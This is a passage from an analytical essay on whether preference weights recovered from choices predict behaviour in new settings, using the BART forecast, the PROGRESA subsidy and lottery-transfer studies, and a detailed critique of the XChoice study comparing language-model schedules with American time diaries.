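Zhang and Ma could correct their twins' averages because real people had already answered the same questions. No such answers exist for a fare nobody has paid yet or a train line that has not opened. A researcher who wants to know how an AI will compare with people there has to carry something over from the old setting, either the record of agreement or the recovered weights. Qi and colleagues argue for the weights. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

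1. Agreement in one setting does not guarantee agreement in another.
2. Trade-off weights stay the same across settings.
3. Choices identify the weights, meaning that only one set of weights can explain them.
4. The AI has steady weights.
5. People have them too.

If all five premises hold, recovered weights are better evidence than match rates for how the AI will compare with people in a new setting. Premise 1 alone shows that choice matching has a limit, but not that recovered weights avoid it.

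### Agreement at the old prices

Language model B, which sided with the traveller at every fare except $90, is a counterexample, and one is enough to establish premise 1. The models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned are a real example, since they scored almost the same on familiar experiments but very differently on new ones.

A model can even predict choices accurately while getting the direction of an effect wrong. Tabular foundation models are AI systems that learn from many tables of data and then predict the missing column of a new one. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* that these systems predict choices accurately, but sometimes predict that raising a price will increase demand. Their predictions also frequently imply a negative or implausible willingness to pay. This can happen because accuracy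 depends only on the prices in the data. If fast trains cost more and most people take them anyway, a predictor can associate high fares with full trains and lose very little accuracy. A railway that used it to plan a fare rise would wrongly expect demand to increase.

Wang and colleagues respond by building the predictions into a choice model whose parameters must be consistent with economic theory. This rules out absurd answers, but a weight with the right sign can still be the wrong size.

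Premise 1 is therefore true but weak, because agreement often survives a small change in price. The same objection applies to weights, since two choosers whose weights agree today may not agree tomorrow if either set changes. The argument depends mostly on premise 2.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had a version of this dispute about forecasting the effects of policy. The Lucas critique, made by Robert Lucas in 1976, is that the regularities economists observe under one policy partly reflect how people have adjusted to it, so they may no longer hold when the policy changes.

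Suppose a government waives the sales tax on bicycles every December. Without the waiver, shops would sell 100 bicycles a month. In December they sell 180. Of the 80 extra buyers, 50 would have bought in the autumn but waited to save the tax. If the waiver were permanent, nobody would have a reason to wait, and sales would rise by only 30%. An official who treats the December increase as a fixed response to price would wrongly expect a rise of 80%.

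The buyers want the same things under both policies, so a model that recovered how much they value a bicycle, their money and having the bicycle sooner could have predicted the smaller rise. Such a prediction requires preferences to stay the same when the policy changes. Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this requirement structural invariance in *The Best of Both Worlds*, a survey of how economists combine such models with experiments. They trace it to Lucas and to earlier work by Jacob Marschak, and consider it critical for evaluating a programme that nobody has tried.

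The Lucas critique supports only premise 1, though people sometimes read it as support for premise 2. It shows that rules of behaviour can change with policy, but it assumes that something underneath them stays the same. Calling a number a weight doesn't make it invariant either. If the official had fitted a logit model to monthly bicycle sales, with one weight on price, that weight would have included the effect of waiting and produced the same bad forecast. Weights carry over to new settings only if the model includes whatever people are adjusting to.

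Official values of travel time illustrate the difficulty. They count an hour of waiting on the platform at twice the rate of an hour on the train, so the weight on an hour changes between the two. A defender of premise 2 can reply that waiting and riding are different attributes, each with its own steady weight. This is reasonable, but if an analyst may add an attribute after every failure, no failure can count as evidence against the premise.

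In a real test, therefore, researchers fix the model before a price or constraint changes, then observe what people choose. Fitting a second formula to the old choices is not such a test, nor is predicting the choices of held-out people who faced the same prices as everyone else. Todd and Wolpin give a further reason to require this kind of test. Researchers usually revise a model until it fits their data, so a good fit to those data is poor evidence that the model is right.

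Forecasts also need more than exchange rates. If the new setting doubles the noise in the traveller's choices, the probability of paying $40 falls from 0.60 to 0.55, although an hour is still worth $30. And every option has features that no model includes, such as an ugly station, and the analyst has to guess these for an option that doesn't exist yet.

### BART before and after it opened

McFadden's BART project ran a test of this kind. Its forecast of 6.3% was close to the actual 6.2%, but its full record is less impressive.

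Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, described the test in a conference paper, *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977). He fitted a logit model to journeys that 771 workers made before BART opened. They could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. The model had separate weights for cost and for several kinds of time. It implied that workers would pay 2.43 minutes' wages to avoid a minute of walking, but only 0.91 minutes' wages to avoid a minute on a bus.

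Train then added BART to the options, using its real times and costs. He assumed that BART was like a bus in every respect the model left out. For example, BART reached on foot got the same allowance for unmeasured features as a bus reached on foot. Under the logit assumption that a new option leaves the ratios between the old options' probabilities unchanged, he could add BART without refitting the model.

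| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The model predicted nearly twice as many BART riders as there were. Almost all of the error came from one option, walking to a BART station. The model predicted that 7.5% of workers would do this, but 0.6% did, or four people in a sample of 635. When Train removed those four people and deleted the option, the predicted and actual BART shares were 6.3% and 6.2%.

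McFadden's table in ACCESS (2002) gives these same predicted and actual shares, to the decimal, for all four ways of getting to work, so the famous forecast appears to be the one left after Train removed its worst error. The unadjusted forecast missed by about as large a factor as BART's own planners did, who expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400, according to ACCESS (2016). Even the adjusted match was partly luck, because only 39 people in the reduced sample took BART, and a share based on so few is uncertain by about one percentage point.

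For premise 2, the cause of the failure matters more than its size. Train compared BART with buses on how people valued time spent riding, walking, waiting for the first vehicle and waiting to transfer. He found no significant difference in any of the four. The allowance for unmeasured features did differ, because something outside the model made walking to BART less attractive than walking to a bus. So the trade-off weights may well have carried over even though the forecast built on them failed.

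With so few BART riders, though, a real difference in the weights could easily have gone undetected. Part of the error also came from the walking times rather than from preferences. The 1975 times were taken from a computer simulation of the bus network planned for 1980, which had more lines, so they were too short. Train also tried two models without the logit assumption about new options. They overpredicted public transport as a whole by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so that assumption was at most part of the problem.

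McCarthy (1982) later compared models from before and after BART opened and found that the earlier weights did transfer. Predictions were generally accurate once he had updated the model to reflect BART's presence, which a forecaster working before the opening could not have done. McCarthy also said that the wider evidence on whether travel models transfer was inconclusive.

### A school subsidy that families had not yet received

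A cleaner test comes from Mexico, where in 1997 the government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about a quarter of family income. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the programme or be in a control group, so researchers could measure its effect without a theory of how parents decide.

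Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict that effect using only data from the control group and from the other group before its payments began. None of these families had received a subsidy, and schools charged no fees, so differences in fees could not be used instead. But children in these villages could work, and their wages varied. A family that sends a child to school gives up the wage, which makes the wage a price of schooling.

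Suppose a family has 2,000 pesos a month and its child could earn another 600. With a school subsidy of 200 pesos, the family will have 2,600 if the child works and 2,200 if the child studies. A second family with 2,200 pesos, no subsidy and a child who could earn 400 faces the same two amounts. If both families have the same preferences and care only about the totals, they should make the same choice. Researchers can then use data on the unsubsidised family to predict how the subsidised one will behave.

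In their actual model, parents decided each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child would study, work or stay at home, taking future consequences into account. It also allowed for three hidden types of household with different preferences.

For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the predicted attendance rates were within a percentage point of the actual ones: 74.9% against 74.4% for girls, and 77.1% against 76.3% for boys. This close match makes the model look more accurate than it was. The model tended to predict attendance without the subsidy a few points too low, so its predictions with the subsidy were close only because it overestimated the subsidy's effect.

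A government wants to know how much a subsidy would change attendance. Starting from the subsidised villages' situation in 1997, Todd and Wolpin predicted that girls' attendance would rise by 10.1 percentage points. The experiment gave estimates between 7.9 and 10.3, depending on the method of comparison, so the prediction for girls was a success. The model predicted a similar rise for boys, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not distinguishable from zero. The model was least accurate for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, overpredicting attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

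The failure for boys is hard to interpret. The comparison covered only families without land, and in the full sample the measured effect for boys was about as large as for girls. The model may have been wrong about boys, or the smaller sample may have given a misleading benchmark. The journal version, Wolpin and Todd (2006), concludes that the predicted impacts track the experimental ones.

PROGRESA gives premise 2 better support than BART does, because the families faced a new incentive and the researchers didn't have to delete an option afterwards. But the forecast assumed that a peso of subsidy affects parents just as a peso of lost wages does, which data from unsubsidised families couldn't test. Estimates that also use the subsidised families suggest that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would have. If so, the assumption would have made the forecast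 too low, which doesn't explain the error for boys, because their forecast was too high.

Todd and Wolpin discuss a similar problem in their 2023 survey. Suppose people feel ashamed to claim a welfare benefit. Data from people who were never offered the benefit can't show how strong the shame is, so a forecast from those data will overstate how many will claim. The old weights may all be correct, but the new setting adds one that nobody could have estimated. The same may have been true of walking to BART.

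Neither BART nor PROGRESA shows how well a method without preference weights would have predicted the same people's choices. Todd and Wolpin cite two studies that made this comparison. In 1982 an American firm offered its workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted several models to earlier departures, and the one in which workers weighed their future options predicted the response better than an ordinary statistical model. Keane and Wolpin forecast the occupations of young men as they aged. Their model of preferences did better than its rival for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar ones. The retirement study is more informative because it tested predictions after an incentive had changed, whereas the young men had only grown older.

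### Lotteries in 44 groups of people

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, using certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that a person considers as good as a given lottery. If someone is indifferent between $3 and a coin flip for $10 or nothing, their certainty equivalent for that coin flip is $3.

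Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two flexible algorithms, using data from 14 papers that covered 44 subject pools, or separate groups of participants. Expected utility theory had one adjustable number, which described how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Their version of prospect theory had four, two of which described how people distort probabilities. The better known algorithm was the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $50, and predicts one amount for each group.

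When the training and test data came from the same pool, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. Prospect theory's average error was only 1.06 times the random forest's, while expected utility's was 1.21 times.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one pool and used it to predict another. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by a benchmark:

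normalized error = error in the new pool / lowest error of any method fitted to the new pool itself

If the best method fitted to the new pool typically misses by $2 and the transferred one misses by $3, the normalized error is 1.5. A value of 1 means that fitting the method elsewhere did not increase the error.

Excluding the best and worst 5% of transfers, prospect theory's normalized errors ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. The forest's largest errors were much higher, and it rarely did much better than prospect theory on any transfer. The gap between the two methods narrowed when they learned from three pools instead of one.

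Andrews and colleagues tested whether flexible algorithms transfer badly because they learn the quirks of one group of people and wrongly expect them in the next. They used 30 pools from a single international study, nearly all of which had answered questions about the same 27 lotteries. If quirks were the problem, the forest should still have transferred badly from one country to another, but the ranges of raw error were indistinguishable across methods. The normalized errors still differed somewhat, though prospect theory and the forest were closer than before.

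The trouble, then, came more from new lotteries than from new people. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary pools. In the first, people value a coin flip for $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory can fit that value exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. In the second pool, people value the same coin flip at $4, so both predictions are $1 too low. In the third, people value a different lottery at $11. It pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

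The real data fit this account. In three of the pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the forest was trained on one of those pools, its error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times when it was trained on any other pool.

These results support a narrower claim than premise 2. One reason to want a formula that relates prizes and probabilities to value is that, unlike a memorised list of answers, it can extend to lotteries that nobody in the first pool had seen. But in the second imaginary pool, people's valuations had changed, and the fitted theory was exactly as out of date as the tree. Across the 30 countries, explicit parameters gave little protection against differences in how people value the same lottery. The form of the theory transferred well, but that does not show that the weights inside it stay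 the same.

The pools also contained different people. Premise 2 is about whether the same chooser keeps the same weights when prices or rules change, so a comparison between groups gives only indirect evidence about it.

The random forest's failures also may not carry over to language models. The forest was trained only on lotteries from one pool, whereas a language model's training text covers lotteries, fares and school fees of every kind. Centaur kept some of its advantage on experiments outside its training data. Each AI has to be tested to find out whether preference weights or agreement with human choices better predicts how it will compare with people.

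In the railway example, model A buys the fast ticket 28 percentage points more often than the traveller does when the fare is $40. A researcher who assumes the gap carries over will expect A to buy more often at $90 as well, but the recovered weights imply that A will buy about 30 points less often than the traveller. Raising the fare to $90 and recording what both choose would show which prediction was better. Both could be wrong if either chooser's weights changed with the fare.

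## A study that compares recovered weights: XChoice on how Americans spend a day

In January 2026, Qi and colleagues published a study that used recovered weights to compare how people and language models divide up 24 hours. They collected the time diaries of 4,307 Americans and schedules that five language models generated for people with the same descriptions. They fitted the same choice model to both and concluded that the language models' schedules reflected different priorities from people's, most of all for Black respondents and for married respondents.

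### Working back from a decision to its weights

XChoice is an inverse optimization method. Ordinary optimization starts with an objective and constraints and looks for the best decision. Inverse optimization, as Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) describe it in *Inverse Optimization*, starts with decisions and looks for an objective, or constraints, that would make those decisions the best available or close to it.

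Suppose someone divides 24 hours among leisure, work and sleep. The value of each activity is its weight times the logarithm of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The plan with the highest total value gives each activity a share of the day equal to its share of the total weight. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 lead to 4 hours of leisure, 8 of work and 12 of sleep. An observer who sees those hours can infer that the weights are in the ratio 1:2:3.

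But the observer could have done the same with 5, 7 and 12 hours, or any other day with some time in each activity. So a perfect fit to a single decision is no evidence that the person was maximizing anything. Chan and colleagues distinguish problems that require every observed decision to be exactly optimal from problems that allow some misfit and minimize it. Data on real people nearly always require allowing some misfit. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, list three reasons: the measurements contain errors, people fall short of their own best choice, or the model has the wrong form.

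Aswani and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who checks the electricity price and the weather forecast each day and then sets the air conditioning. They assume that the homeowner's taste for comfort stays the same as the price and weather change, so how much the setting changes with the price indicates how much the homeowner values comfort.

Aswani and colleagues also show that more data can bring an estimate's predictions as close to the truth as the chosen form of model allows, even if that form is wrong, but can bring the weights to their true values only if the form is right. They also prove that two earlier estimation methods settle on incorrect values however much data they receive.

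Each person in XChoice's data appears once and has the same 1,440 minutes. The data vary only in who the people are and what they did, and nothing changes the way the homeowner's prices do.

### Real diaries and composed days

The diaries come from the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers telephone people and ask what they did the day before. Qi and colleagues began with 8,548 respondents and excluded some, including those with missing earnings, which left a sample of people in work. They sorted the time in each diary into four activities. The average respondent spent 247 minutes on work, 266 on leisure, 578 on sleep and personal care, and 349 on "Other", which presumably includes housework, meals and looking after children.

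The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All five are now old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and that of Claude from February 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but they can still be used to judge the method.

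Each model received a one-paragraph description of a respondent and was told to divide that person's day into the four activities in a way that maximized overall happiness. The survey respondents had reported what they did the day before, whether or not it made them happy. Some of the difference between their diaries and the models' answers may therefore arise because the models were, in effect, recommending how to spend a day.

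### From minutes to weights

The choice model is the one in the three-activity example, with a fourth activity added:

utility = θ(work) × ln(work) + θ(leisure) × ln(leisure) + θ(sleep) × ln(sleep) + θ(other) × ln(other)

The minutes have to add up to 1,440. Each θ is an intercept plus an adjustment for each of the person's characteristics: age, sex, education, earnings, race, and whether a spouse or unmarried partner lives in the household. Qi and colleagues compare these adjustments, or weights. They set the intercept and weights for Other to zero, so a positive work weight for being married would mean that married people spend more time on work, relative to Other, than people without a partner do.

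XChoice estimated the weights by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and recorded time. It did this separately for the diaries and for each language model's answers, then compared the results in two ways.

The mean deviation is the average distance between a model's weight and the human one. Cosine similarity treats the three weights for a characteristic (one each for work, leisure and sleep) as an arrow and compares directions:

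cosine similarity = (sum of human weight × model weight) / (length of human arrow × length of model arrow)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect it, so a model would still score 1 if its married and single people differed in the same pattern as real people but only a tenth as much.

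### Black and married respondents

Claude 3.7 came closest to people, with a mean deviation of 0.094, and Qwen 2.5 was furthest, at 0.189. The largest gaps that Qi and colleagues single out concern race and marriage. For Black respondents, the human weight on work was 0.216, while the models' weights ranged from −0.008 for DeepSeek to 0.163 for Llama. For married respondents, the human weight was −0.236, Claude's was −0.119, and the other four models' weights were close to zero, two of them slightly positive.

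Qi and colleagues also ran ordinary regressions on shares of the day. They don't regard those coefficients as trade-off weights, but the coefficients can be converted into minutes. Married people spent about 20 minutes less on work than comparable people with no partner, 23 less on leisure and 19 less on sleep and personal care. All of that time, about an hour, went to the Other category. Black respondents showed the opposite pattern, spending about 48 minutes less on Other than comparable white respondents. The table gives the corresponding difference for each language model.

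| Difference in minutes spent on Other | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married, compared with no partner | +61 | −4 | +15 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Black, compared with white | −48 | −5 | 0 | +3 | −10 | +1 |

So the two headline gaps largely reflect the same difference, which is that real people's time on Other varies a good deal with their circumstances and the language models' hardly varies. Qi and colleagues interpret the gaps as priorities that the models have encoded. It is at least as plausible that the gaps arose because the models weren't told what Other covers. The printed prompt doesn't define it, and the printed system instruction lists only work, leisure and other as activities, leaving out sleep.

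The result for marriage has a further problem, because the printed prompt gives gender, age, race, education and weekly income, but not marital status. A model that received only this had no information about who was married, so weights near zero would have been the best it could do. GPT-4o probably did receive marital status, since it gave married people 51 minutes less leisure than single people, too large a difference to come from guessing by age and income. Llama's and Qwen's answers barely changed with marriage, and the printed material doesn't show whether they received it.

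### What goes into the deviation score

The criticisms from here on are readings of the paper as printed, and Qi and colleagues' code or data might answer some of them.

Averaging the gaps over all ten characteristics and all three activities reproduces the published 0.094 and 0.189. Two of the ten characteristics are being Native American (0.8% of the sample) and being a Pacific Islander (0.2%, or about nine people). Qi and colleagues left both groups out of their main chart because the estimates were too imprecise. The score still includes them and weights every characteristic equally, so the gaps for about nine Pacific Islanders count as much as those for some 2,300 married people. The second column below excludes these two groups.

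| | All ten characteristics | Without the two smallest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| A second sample of people (expected) | 0.087 | 0.037 |

Qwen moves from last place to third, almost level with DeepSeek. Three-fifths of its total deviation came from the two small groups.

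The last row estimates what real people would score. Human weights have sampling error, and the published confidence intervals imply that another sample of 4,307 Americans would differ from the first by about 0.087 on the full score. Claude's 0.094 is only slightly worse. On the better-measured characteristics, the benchmark falls to 0.037 and every language model scores much worse, so the models do differ from people in how their days vary between groups. The full score obscures this difference because it includes weights that can't be estimated from so few respondents.

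The score also leaves out the intercepts, which set the basic division of the day before any adjustment for who the person is. The language models differ most from people on these intercepts. For leisure, the human intercept is 0.33 and the models' range from 1.04 to 1.75. For work, the human intercept is 0.08 and the models' range from 1.27 to 2.15. Claude's intercepts differ from the human ones by an average of 1.32 across the three activities, about fourteen times its published deviation. Claude ranks third on the intercepts, behind GPT-4o and Llama.

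It can be reasonable to leave the intercepts out of the score. An intercept absorbs whatever is odd about the prompt or the survey, including the vagueness of Other, and someone who cares only about how a model treats different groups may want that removed. But a low score then doesn't show that the model divides up a day as people do. Comparing average minutes, the simplest kind of choice matching, would catch what the score misses. Qi and colleagues make this comparison in their charts, and they remark that the models give far too little time to Other and often produce much the same template schedule for everybody.

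### A weight of zero and a day without work

The printed formula implies that people spend no time on Other, because its values are set to zero and, under log utility, an activity's share of the day is its share of the total weight. People actually spend 349 minutes a day on it. Some other estimates also make no sense in the formula. The human intercept for work is 0.076 and the adjustment for being married is −0.236, so a married person who was otherwise at the baseline would have a weight of −0.16 on work and would want to do as little of it as possible.

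A likely explanation is that the estimation used exponentials:

share of an activity = exp(θ for that activity) / sum of exp(θ) over all four

Choosing zero is then harmless, because exp(0) is 1, so Other keeps a positive share. The baseline respondent (white, with no partner, and average in age, education and pay) would spend about 265 minutes on Other with the human intercepts, and between 59 and 120 minutes with the language models' intercepts.

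Researchers already use this formula to describe how people divide things up. *Multivariate Fractional Regression Estimation of Econometric Share Models* (Mullahy, 2015) studies regressions of this family and applies them to how American households split their savings among financial assets. *Deconstructing Gender Differences in Experienced Well-Being Among Older Adults* follows Mullahy in using the formula for how older men and women in developing countries spend their days, with one of five activities set to zero. Its coefficients measure associations between gender and time use. If XChoice used the same formula, calling its coefficients preferences requires a justification beyond the formula itself.

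The extra assumption would have to be that people maximize log utility, and the diaries fit that assumption badly. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so nobody with a positive weight on work would choose a day without any. Yet at least a quarter of the diaries record no work. The fitted model can treat those days only as large errors around some positive ideal amount, although most of them are surely just days off.

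XChoice's weights also do not measure trade-offs as the traveller's did, because they apply to features of the person rather than features of the options. Dividing the weight on being married by the weight on age does not give a rate at which anyone could exchange one thing for another. A respondent can trade leisure for work, but always minute for minute, because the day has a fixed length. At the best division of the day, the last minute of every activity is worth the same, whatever the weights are.

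The recovered weights therefore contain little information beyond how much time each group spends on each activity, at least while everyone has the same 24 hours and the model includes no prices. As applied here, XChoice is closer to matching choices by subgroup than to recovering how people trade one activity off against another.

The survey data did allow a better approach. An hour of leisure costs a worker an hour's pay, and pay varies, as children's wages did in the Mexican villages. Qi and colleagues included earnings only as another characteristic that shifts the weights. A model that treated the hourly wage as the price of free time could have estimated how people trade money against free time, provided that high and low earners don't differ in their tastes.

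The sex variable in these estimates is probably coded the opposite way from what the paper reports. Qi and colleagues say they coded men as 1 and women as 0, and their regression would then imply that men have about 50 minutes less leisure a day than comparable women. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), men have about 48 minutes more, 5.6 hours against 4.8. This doesn't affect the comparison between people and language models, which used the same coding for both, but anyone reading the table to learn what men prefer would draw the opposite conclusion from the right one.

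### Yesterday and a typical day

Survey respondents report on one particular day, while the prompt is about a typical day. This difference matters because half of the sample reports on a weekend day, to ensure good measurements of weekends, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* page on sample design. In 2025, 81% of employed people worked on an average weekday, compared with 30% on an average weekend day.

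Analysts normally correct for the extra weekends by giving those diaries less weight. The average of 247 minutes of work a day in Qi and colleagues' sample suggests that they did not. Full-time workers work about 8.5 hours on the weekdays they work and 5.5 hours on the weekend days they work. Combined with the shares above, these hours give an average of about 256 minutes a day if the diaries are split evenly between weekdays and weekend days, and about 323 if they are weighted to match a true week of five weekdays and two weekend days. The sample's average is much closer to the first figure, though the calculation is rough because it applies full-time hours to everyone with a job.

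Even a corrected average would be an odd target, because it mixes eight-hour workdays with days off, and hardly anyone works the average number of hours on a given day. A language model that is asked about a "typical day" and answers with eight hours of work has sensibly described a working day, but compared with these diaries it appears to put far too much weight on work. Some of the gap in the intercepts must come from this mismatch. Naming the day of the week in the prompt would remove much of it.

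The survey also samples extra Black and Hispanic households and extra households with children. Neither the printed prompt nor the choice model's list of characteristics includes children. Married people are more likely to have children at home, so part of the hour that they add to Other may reflect parenthood. A language model reading the printed description would have had to guess whether the person had children.

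### Adding research findings to the prompt

After identifying the largest gaps, Qi and colleagues tried to close them with retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant text and adds it to a language model's prompt. They drew short findings from academic papers, 50 on marriage and time use and 43 on race and time use. For each respondent, a program picked the three findings worded most like the person's description, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 then generated the day again with those findings in the prompt. The table gives the cosine similarity between the models' weights and the human weights.

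| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, married | 0.276 | 0.741 |
| DeepSeek-V3, married | 0.704 | −0.015 |
| GPT-4o, Black | −0.827 | −0.782 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Black | −0.774 | −0.673 |

Qi and colleagues suggest that retrieval helps where a model has a real gap in its knowledge and can do harm where the model already agrees with people. This explanation fits the two results for marriage, but it fits the results for race less well, because GPT-4o's score of −0.827, the worst starting score of the four, improved the least.

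A simpler explanation may lie in the retrieved findings themselves. One published example is a 53-year-old married Black man with an advanced degree, but all three findings retrieved for him describe urban African American adolescents, including how much television they watch and how little homework they do. In the marriage experiment, the findings retrieved for the same man were about how spouses' expected wages affect bargaining within a household, not how many minutes married people spend on any activity. Text like this can change a model's answers even though it contains no information about how the respondent lives.

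DeepSeek's sharp drop in similarity on marriage may also be smaller than it looks. Its three weights for married people were −0.106 for leisure, −0.030 for work and −0.023 for sleep, against human weights of −0.249, −0.236 and −0.187. It responded to marriage less than a third as strongly as people do, but its similarity was high because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights. When the weights are this small, small changes can greatly alter their direction. Moving each of DeepSeek's weights to the upper end of its own 95% confidence interval would cut the similarity from 0.86 to 0.16 without any intervention. The three weights would tend to move together because they are all measured against Other.

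Those figures start from 0.86 rather than the published 0.704 because the main table of weights doesn't reproduce the "before" column. For GPT-4o and Black respondents, the printed weights give a similarity of about 0.40, but the "before" column lists −0.827. The intervention's starting points therefore seem to come from a different set of estimates. We also can't tell how much of any change in the table is due to retrieval without knowing how much the similarity varies between runs with the same prompt.

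### The check for stable weights

Qi and colleagues argue that their weights should survive changes in circumstances better than ordinary regression coefficients do, citing the Lucas critique. To check, they made four changes to the data, estimated the weights again and measured how far they had moved:

- They added half a standard deviation to the weekly earnings of everyone at or below the median.
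- They added ten years to the age of one in ten people between 25 and 34.
- They resampled the respondents so that the Asian share rose by two percentage points and the white share fell by two.
- They resampled people aged 30 to 44 so that the share with a spouse rose by three percentage points.

XChoice's weights moved less than the regression's every time. Relative to the overall size of the estimates, the change in earnings moved XChoice's weights by 2.5% and the regression's by 4.3%. The change in racial mix moved XChoice's weights by 15% and the regression's by 75%. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that XChoice captures stable underlying values.

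Nobody in this check made a new choice. The first change attached higher earnings to the same diaries, as if half the sample had received a raise and no one had changed their hours. A method that had recovered how time use depends on pay should give some sign that the data are wrong. Adding ten years to people's ages likewise only puts errors into the data. The two resampling exercises count some of the original respondents more often and others less often, which tests how much the estimates depend on the mix of respondents. This is useful, but it doesn't test premise 2, which is about what the same people do when their circumstances change.

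The comparison with regression is also lopsided. The coefficients for the roughly nine Pacific Islanders make up more than half of the squared size of the human regression estimates, and they can change a great deal depending on which of the nine the resampling by race draws. These coefficients may account for much of the 75%.

Qi and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations, where they write that invariance is an empirical property, not a guarantee, and that weights may drift when institutions or preferences change substantially. They acknowledge that their estimates depend on the model's assumed form and normalization, and that omitted variables or unmodelled differences between people can bias the estimates. XChoice also works only for choices with a clear objective, definite constraints and trade-offs that can be written down, which rules out most of what people ask language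 models to do, such as open-ended writing or negotiation. They also warn against treating a group's weights as a standard for how its members should live.

A test of premise 2 would need diaries from the same people before and after a change in what they could do with their day, such as a shorter working week or a longer commute, and language models that had to plan for the same change. The partial shutdown of the US federal government that began in October 2025 was roughly this kind of change, because it suddenly altered some people's working days. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics was also affected and suspended its interviews, so the survey has no diaries from September 30 to November 11.

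## When different preferences explain the same choices

Diaries from before and after a change in the working day would reveal people's weights only if exactly one set of weights could explain both. This is premise 3, that choices identify weights. Choice noise, badly chosen questions and people's mistakes can each make this premise false. Noise is the easiest to deal with and mistakes are the hardest.

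### Strong preferences or consistent choices

Language model A's weights were five times the traveller's, which could reflect stronger preferences or less noise. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows that collecting more choices cannot determine which.

The exchange rate escapes this problem, and a researcher can estimate it directly by writing the score as

V = −w × (dollars + r × hours)

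where w is the weight on a dollar and r is the exchange rate. The traveller has w = 0.02 and r = 30, A has 0.10 and 30, and B has 0.02 and 60. Some applied researchers treat this formula as a rival to the usual one and credit it with a better fit. But Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that the two are the same model unless weights vary randomly from person to person. They give the same fit, the same exchange rates and the same margins of error.

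The parameter w is the weight on money, not a measure of consistency. Suppose a pay rise halves the traveller's weight on a dollar, from 0.02 to 0.01, and leaves the weight on an hour at 0.6. An hour is now worth $60, up from $30. If the pay rise had halved both weights, an hour would still be worth $30, and the traveller would only have become less consistent. An analyst who lets income multiply the whole formula therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that income has no effect on the value of time.

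In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for comparing whole sets of weights. Researchers fit the choice model to each chooser separately, then to both together, with one shared set of weights and a single multiplier for the second chooser. If the joint model fits almost as well, the two choosers differ at most in scale, and a further test checks whether the multiplier differs from 1. For the traveller and A, the joint model fits just as well with a multiplier of 5. For the traveller and B, no single multiplier works, because it would have to be 1 for money and 2 for time.

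The same precaution applies to comparisons among people. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers argue that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is a scale effect, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others.

Exchange rates become unreliable when the price weight is close to zero. With a weight of 0.6 on an hour, a price weight of 0.001 implies $600 an hour and a price weight of 0.0005 implies $1,200. But the chance of accepting a $40 offer differs by at most half a percentage point between the two, so a researcher could not distinguish them with an ordinary sample. If a researcher estimates that a language model values an hour at $1,200, the result probably shows only that price hardly affects the model's choices.

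Choices with no noise cause a different problem. Suppose a language model always pays when an hour costs $10 or $20 and never pays when it costs $45 or $70. Every exchange rate between $20 and $45 fits these choices perfectly, so the logit model can't identify one. Its weights grow without limit because larger weights always fit a little better. The remedy is to ask about more prices between $20 and $45.

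### When price and time move together

Suppose that every fast train in the data costs exactly $40 for each hour it saves. The table compares three travellers, with weights given per hour saved and per dollar paid.

| Weight per hour | Weight per dollar | Value of an hour | Lead of the fast train, per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | $30 | 0.6 − 40 × 0.02 = −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | $20 | 0.2 − 40 × 0.01 = −0.2 |
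| 3.8 | 0.10 | $38 | 3.8 − 40 × 0.10 = −0.2 |

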